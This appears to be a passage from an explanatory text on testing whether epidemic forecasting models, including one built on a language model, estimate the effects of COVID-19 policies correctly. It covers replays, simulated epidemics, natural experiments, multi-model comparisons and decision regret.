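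The model described earlier overestimated a mandate's effect threefold because public alarm had coincided with the mandate. If researchers replay a second outbreak in which the two coincide again, the model's forecast will be right even though its estimate of the mandate's effect is wrong. Continuing the replay until after the mandate ends could reveal the error if people stayed careful, because growth would then rise less than the model predicts.

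A government's later policies also contain information about the epidemic. Suppose a network has learned, like model A in the opening comparison, to associate lifted restrictions with falling cases. Telling it that a government lifted its restrictions will improve its forecast, even though the network is wrong about the direction of the policy's effect. Correctly learned policy effects would produce the improvement in Google's replay, but it could also have other causes.

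Fitting can also hide errors. Mao and colleagues multiply all contacts in their transmission model by a single correction factor, which they adjust until the model matches recorded admissions. With this factor, even a version that kept everyone's contacts at pre-pandemic levels, regardless of government policy, came within about 2% of total admissions between March 2020 and July 2021. But it predicted 24% too many admissions among adults under 65 and 10% too few among older people. Comparing predictions with data not used in the fit, here the ages of patients, can therefore expose a model that matches the total for the wrong reasons.

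In the replays, Mao and colleagues fixed the factor at its average over the latest four weeks, so it could not compensate for later errors. When they fitted the whole period with GPT-4o mini, the language model used in the replays, the median factor was 1.59. The model therefore usually predicted too few contacts to explain the admissions, which may be why GABLE overstated the fall after a month.

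GABLE's other scenarios have no recorded outcomes. In late November 2020, closing schools would have given the same average stringency, 74.5, as postponing the planned relaxation by a week. GABLE predicts that closing schools would have cut contacts by 15.9% and admissions by 11.4%, compared with 2.9% and 5.3% for the postponement. It can distinguish the two policies because the contact diaries record where people met. The difference is plausible, but Mao and colleagues state that success with the real policies does not show that any particular counterfactual effect is accurate.

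### Simulated epidemics with known answers

A simulated epidemic can be run twice, with a policy and without it, so the true effect is known. Researchers hide the second run, fit a model to the first, and compare the model's estimate with the truth. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, used this test on a hybrid whose contact rate is

β₀ × (policy factor) × (media factor) × (compliance factor)

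inside an SEIR model. Each factor is 1 minus a maximum reduction times an input between 0 and 1, such as the strictness of policy. A small neural network sets compliance from recent cases and policy strictness. Its weights cannot be negative, so people never become less careful as risk rises, and further constraints keep compliance from changing abruptly.

The simulated epidemics came from an agent-based model, which follows individual people. In all 27 experiments the estimated effect was within 15% of the true one, and every 95% interval contained the truth. The intervals were fairly narrow, with an average width of 23.4% of the effect. Intervals with only 90% coverage would also contain the truth in all 27 experiments about one time in 17, so the result supports good calibration but doesn't measure it precisely.

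Wang and colleagues compared their hybrid's forecasts with those of three SEIR variants, two data-driven methods and two neural models based on differential equations. They note that two of the SEIR variants can also make counterfactual predictions, but they do not report how accurately any of these other models estimated the same effects, so readers cannot tell whether the hybrid is unusually good or the simulated problems were easy.

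The simulator may favour the hybrid, depending on how its simulated people behave. Wang and colleagues describe it as structurally different from their model. It does follow individuals rather than compartments, but a large population of individuals who mix at random behaves on average much like an SEIR model. If the simulated people also cut their contacts in proportion to policy strictness and grow steadily more careful as cases rise, the simulator has the hybrid's main assumptions built in. A harder test would include people who tire of restrictions while cases are still rising, or a government that acts on information hidden from the model. Callaway and Li's simulations were informative because a popular method found an effect even though the simulated policy had none.

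Wang and colleagues also tested forecasts under a lockdown stricter than any in the training data. Strictness was at most 0.3 for the first 20 days and 0.9 from day 21. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Model | Can it take policy as an input? | Error without a shift | Error under the new lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN (neural network) | No | 7.3 | 90.9 |
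| Prophet (statistical) | No | 10.8 | 59.2 |
| EARTH (neural and mechanistic) | No | 8.9 | 34.2 |
| SEIR with a policy step | Yes | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| SL-BiLEM | Yes | 7.1 | 10.9 |

The two models that can represent a lockdown did best, as expected. Of the two, SL-BiLEM had half the error of the simpler SEIR model, which is a more useful result. The errors without a shift are identical to those in a separate test on schools in Illinois, so the percentage increases in error that the paper emphasises may compare different datasets.

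A good forecast can reveal little about the effect of policy. SL-BiLEM had the lowest error of eight models on real data from the outbreak aboard the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship in February 2020. The records begin on the day the quarantine began, and Wang and colleagues set strictness at 0.8 throughout, so a high β₀ with a strong policy effect fits the data as well as a low β₀ with a weak one. Lifting the quarantine raises the contact rate by 19% if the maximum policy reduction is 0.2, but nearly triples it if it is 0.8. Both values are within the range the researchers considered, and their default is 0.5.

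### Places that changed policy at different times

In real epidemics, comparing similar places that adopt a policy at different times can substitute for the second run. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 weekly cases, growing at an exponential rate of 0.3 a week. One closes schools now, which cuts the rate to 0.1, and the other waits four weeks. By then the first has about 1,490 weekly cases and the second 3,320. A researcher can keep both regions out of a network's training data, give it their histories and policies, and check whether it predicts the ratio of 0.45 between the first region's cases and the second's. The test needs both regions because a network that predicts 1,490 for each would be right about the first but miss the effect of closing schools.

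This natural experiment compares two observed outcomes, so it tests the policy effect more directly than a replay. Like difference-in-differences, it still assumes that the regions' epidemics would have developed similarly under the same policy.

The benchmark itself can be uncertain. With one version of difference-in-differences, Liu and colleagues estimated that stay-at-home orders in US counties cut R by 17%, with an interval from 0 to 32%. The standard version gave 7%, with an interval from 2.5% to 10.6%. A forecaster that implied a 5% cut and one that implied 25% would both fall within the wider interval, so the comparison could reveal a gross error but not which of these two was more accurate.

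A natural experiment also needs overlap, meaning comparable places that chose the other policy. Such places become rarer as the number of policies grows. The Oxford tracker covers 395 countries, states and other places for 1,096 days, or 432,920 place-days. The next table shows how many place-days each combination of policy levels would have if governments had spread their choices evenly.

| Policies | Possible combinations | Place-days per combination |
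|---|---|---|
| Schools | 4 | 108,230 |
| Schools and workplaces | 16 | 27,058 |
| Also public events and gatherings | 240 | 1,804 |
| The Cognizant predictor's eight | 43,200 | 10 |
| All 12 in the XPRIZE challenge | 7,776,000 | 0.06 |

At least 94% of the combinations open to XPRIZE teams never appear in the tracker's records. If governments kept each combination for two weeks, the records could contain at most about 31,000 combinations, or 0.4% of those open to teams. The real number is smaller because many governments adopted the same combinations. CovidLLM's 13 policies with five levels each allow 1.2 billion combinations, but its training data cover only about 5,000 state-weeks. A fair comparison also requires places with similar epidemics, which further reduces the number of usable comparisons.

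A model can predict the effects of untried combinations of policies by assuming how the separate effects combine. The transmission-rate formula multiplies them, so 12 policies need only 12 coefficients. Estimating these requires data in which each policy varies separately, but not data on every combination. Natural experiments can test the separate effects one at a time, but they cannot test the multiplication for a combination nobody has tried. A neural forecaster without such a formula also has to extrapolate, by a rule that its users cannot read.

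### When independent models agree

A recommendation is less likely to depend on one team's error if several teams reach it using different models. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison, organised early in the pandemic. Sixteen groups used 17 models to project the six months from 15 May 2020 in a typical US county of 100,000 people, with schools closed throughout. Ten models were compartmental and one was a neural network.

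The options were to keep nonessential workplaces closed, to reopen them when daily cases fell below 5% of their peak, to reopen two weeks after the peak, or to reopen immediately. The groups submitted projections, discussed the anonymous results and then revised them. The discussion was useful because some groups had understood "closed" differently and had counted days of closure from different dates.

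The models produced largely the same ranking, with longer closure leading to fewer infections, deaths and hospital admissions, but their numerical estimates differed widely. A single model usually captured less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection. That projection gave a 34% chance of exceeding the county's 200 hospital beds if it reopened two weeks after the peak, compared with 11% if it stayed closed, although the median peaks were similar.

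The agreement on ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because in almost any model in which closing workplaces reduces contacts, keeping them closed for six months reduces infections during those months. The study stopped counting in November, so it left out any rebound after the closure ended. In Report 9, a rebound of this kind made some stronger packages worse.

Shea and colleagues compared the projection for one option, closure, with observed deaths. In 84 counties of similar size that kept at least partial stay-at-home orders until November, the median number of reported deaths was 48. The combined projection for closure had a median of 73 and a 50% prediction interval of 12 to 228, so it agreed reasonably well with the observed median, but the interval was very wide. This comparison tests the projected number of deaths under closure, but the value of closure depends on how that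 number differs from deaths in counties that reopened.

### Scoring the decision

The size of that difference matters because closing workplaces also does harm. Suppose a government judges one day of closed workplaces to be as bad as 200 infections. The table treats the study's median projections as true and adds a hypothetical model that predicts half as many infections for every option.

| Option | Infections | Days closed | True total cost | Total cost in the hypothetical model |
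|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,500 | 184 | 45,300 | 41,100 |
| Reopen at 5% of peak | 16,400 | 129 | 42,200 | 34,000 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | 26,000 | 96 | 45,200 | 32,200 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 | 48,100 | 24,100 |

The hypothetical model ranks the options correctly by infections, yet it leads the government to reopen at once, with a total loss equivalent to 48,100 infections. The best option would have had a loss of 42,200. The difference, about 5,900, is the regret, which is how much worse the chosen option turned out than the best one available. If the government had given a day of closure a different weight, the same model might have led to the best choice and had no regret. Regret thus measures the errors that matter to a particular decision, and depends on what the government values.

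*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) similarly distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches what happened, from its value, meaning the benefit of the decisions it informs. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies the idea to dividing limited resources. Suppose a region has 100 spare beds, and two towns turn out to need 70 and 30. Dividing the beds according to a forecast of 60 and 40 would leave the first town ten beds short. A forecast of 140 and 60 is far less accurate, but dividing the beds in that proportion would meet both towns' needs exactly.

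Regret is easy to calculate for beds because both towns' needs are recorded wherever the beds go. A restriction changes the outcome, so calculating its regret requires an estimate of the cases that would have followed under the other options. That estimate has to come from a model, a simulator or a natural experiment, with the weaknesses already described. The XPRIZE organisers' scores had the same limitation because a single predictor estimated the cases under every plan.

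Planners can instead look for a policy whose results stay acceptable under many assumptions. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, tested 78 reopening plans this way. In the simulations, some plans that looked sensible led to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions, and fixed case thresholds for reopening sometimes did worse than thresholds that changed over time. A plan that gives acceptable results across such simulations is safer than one tuned to a single forecast, provided the range of assumptions includes something close to the truth.
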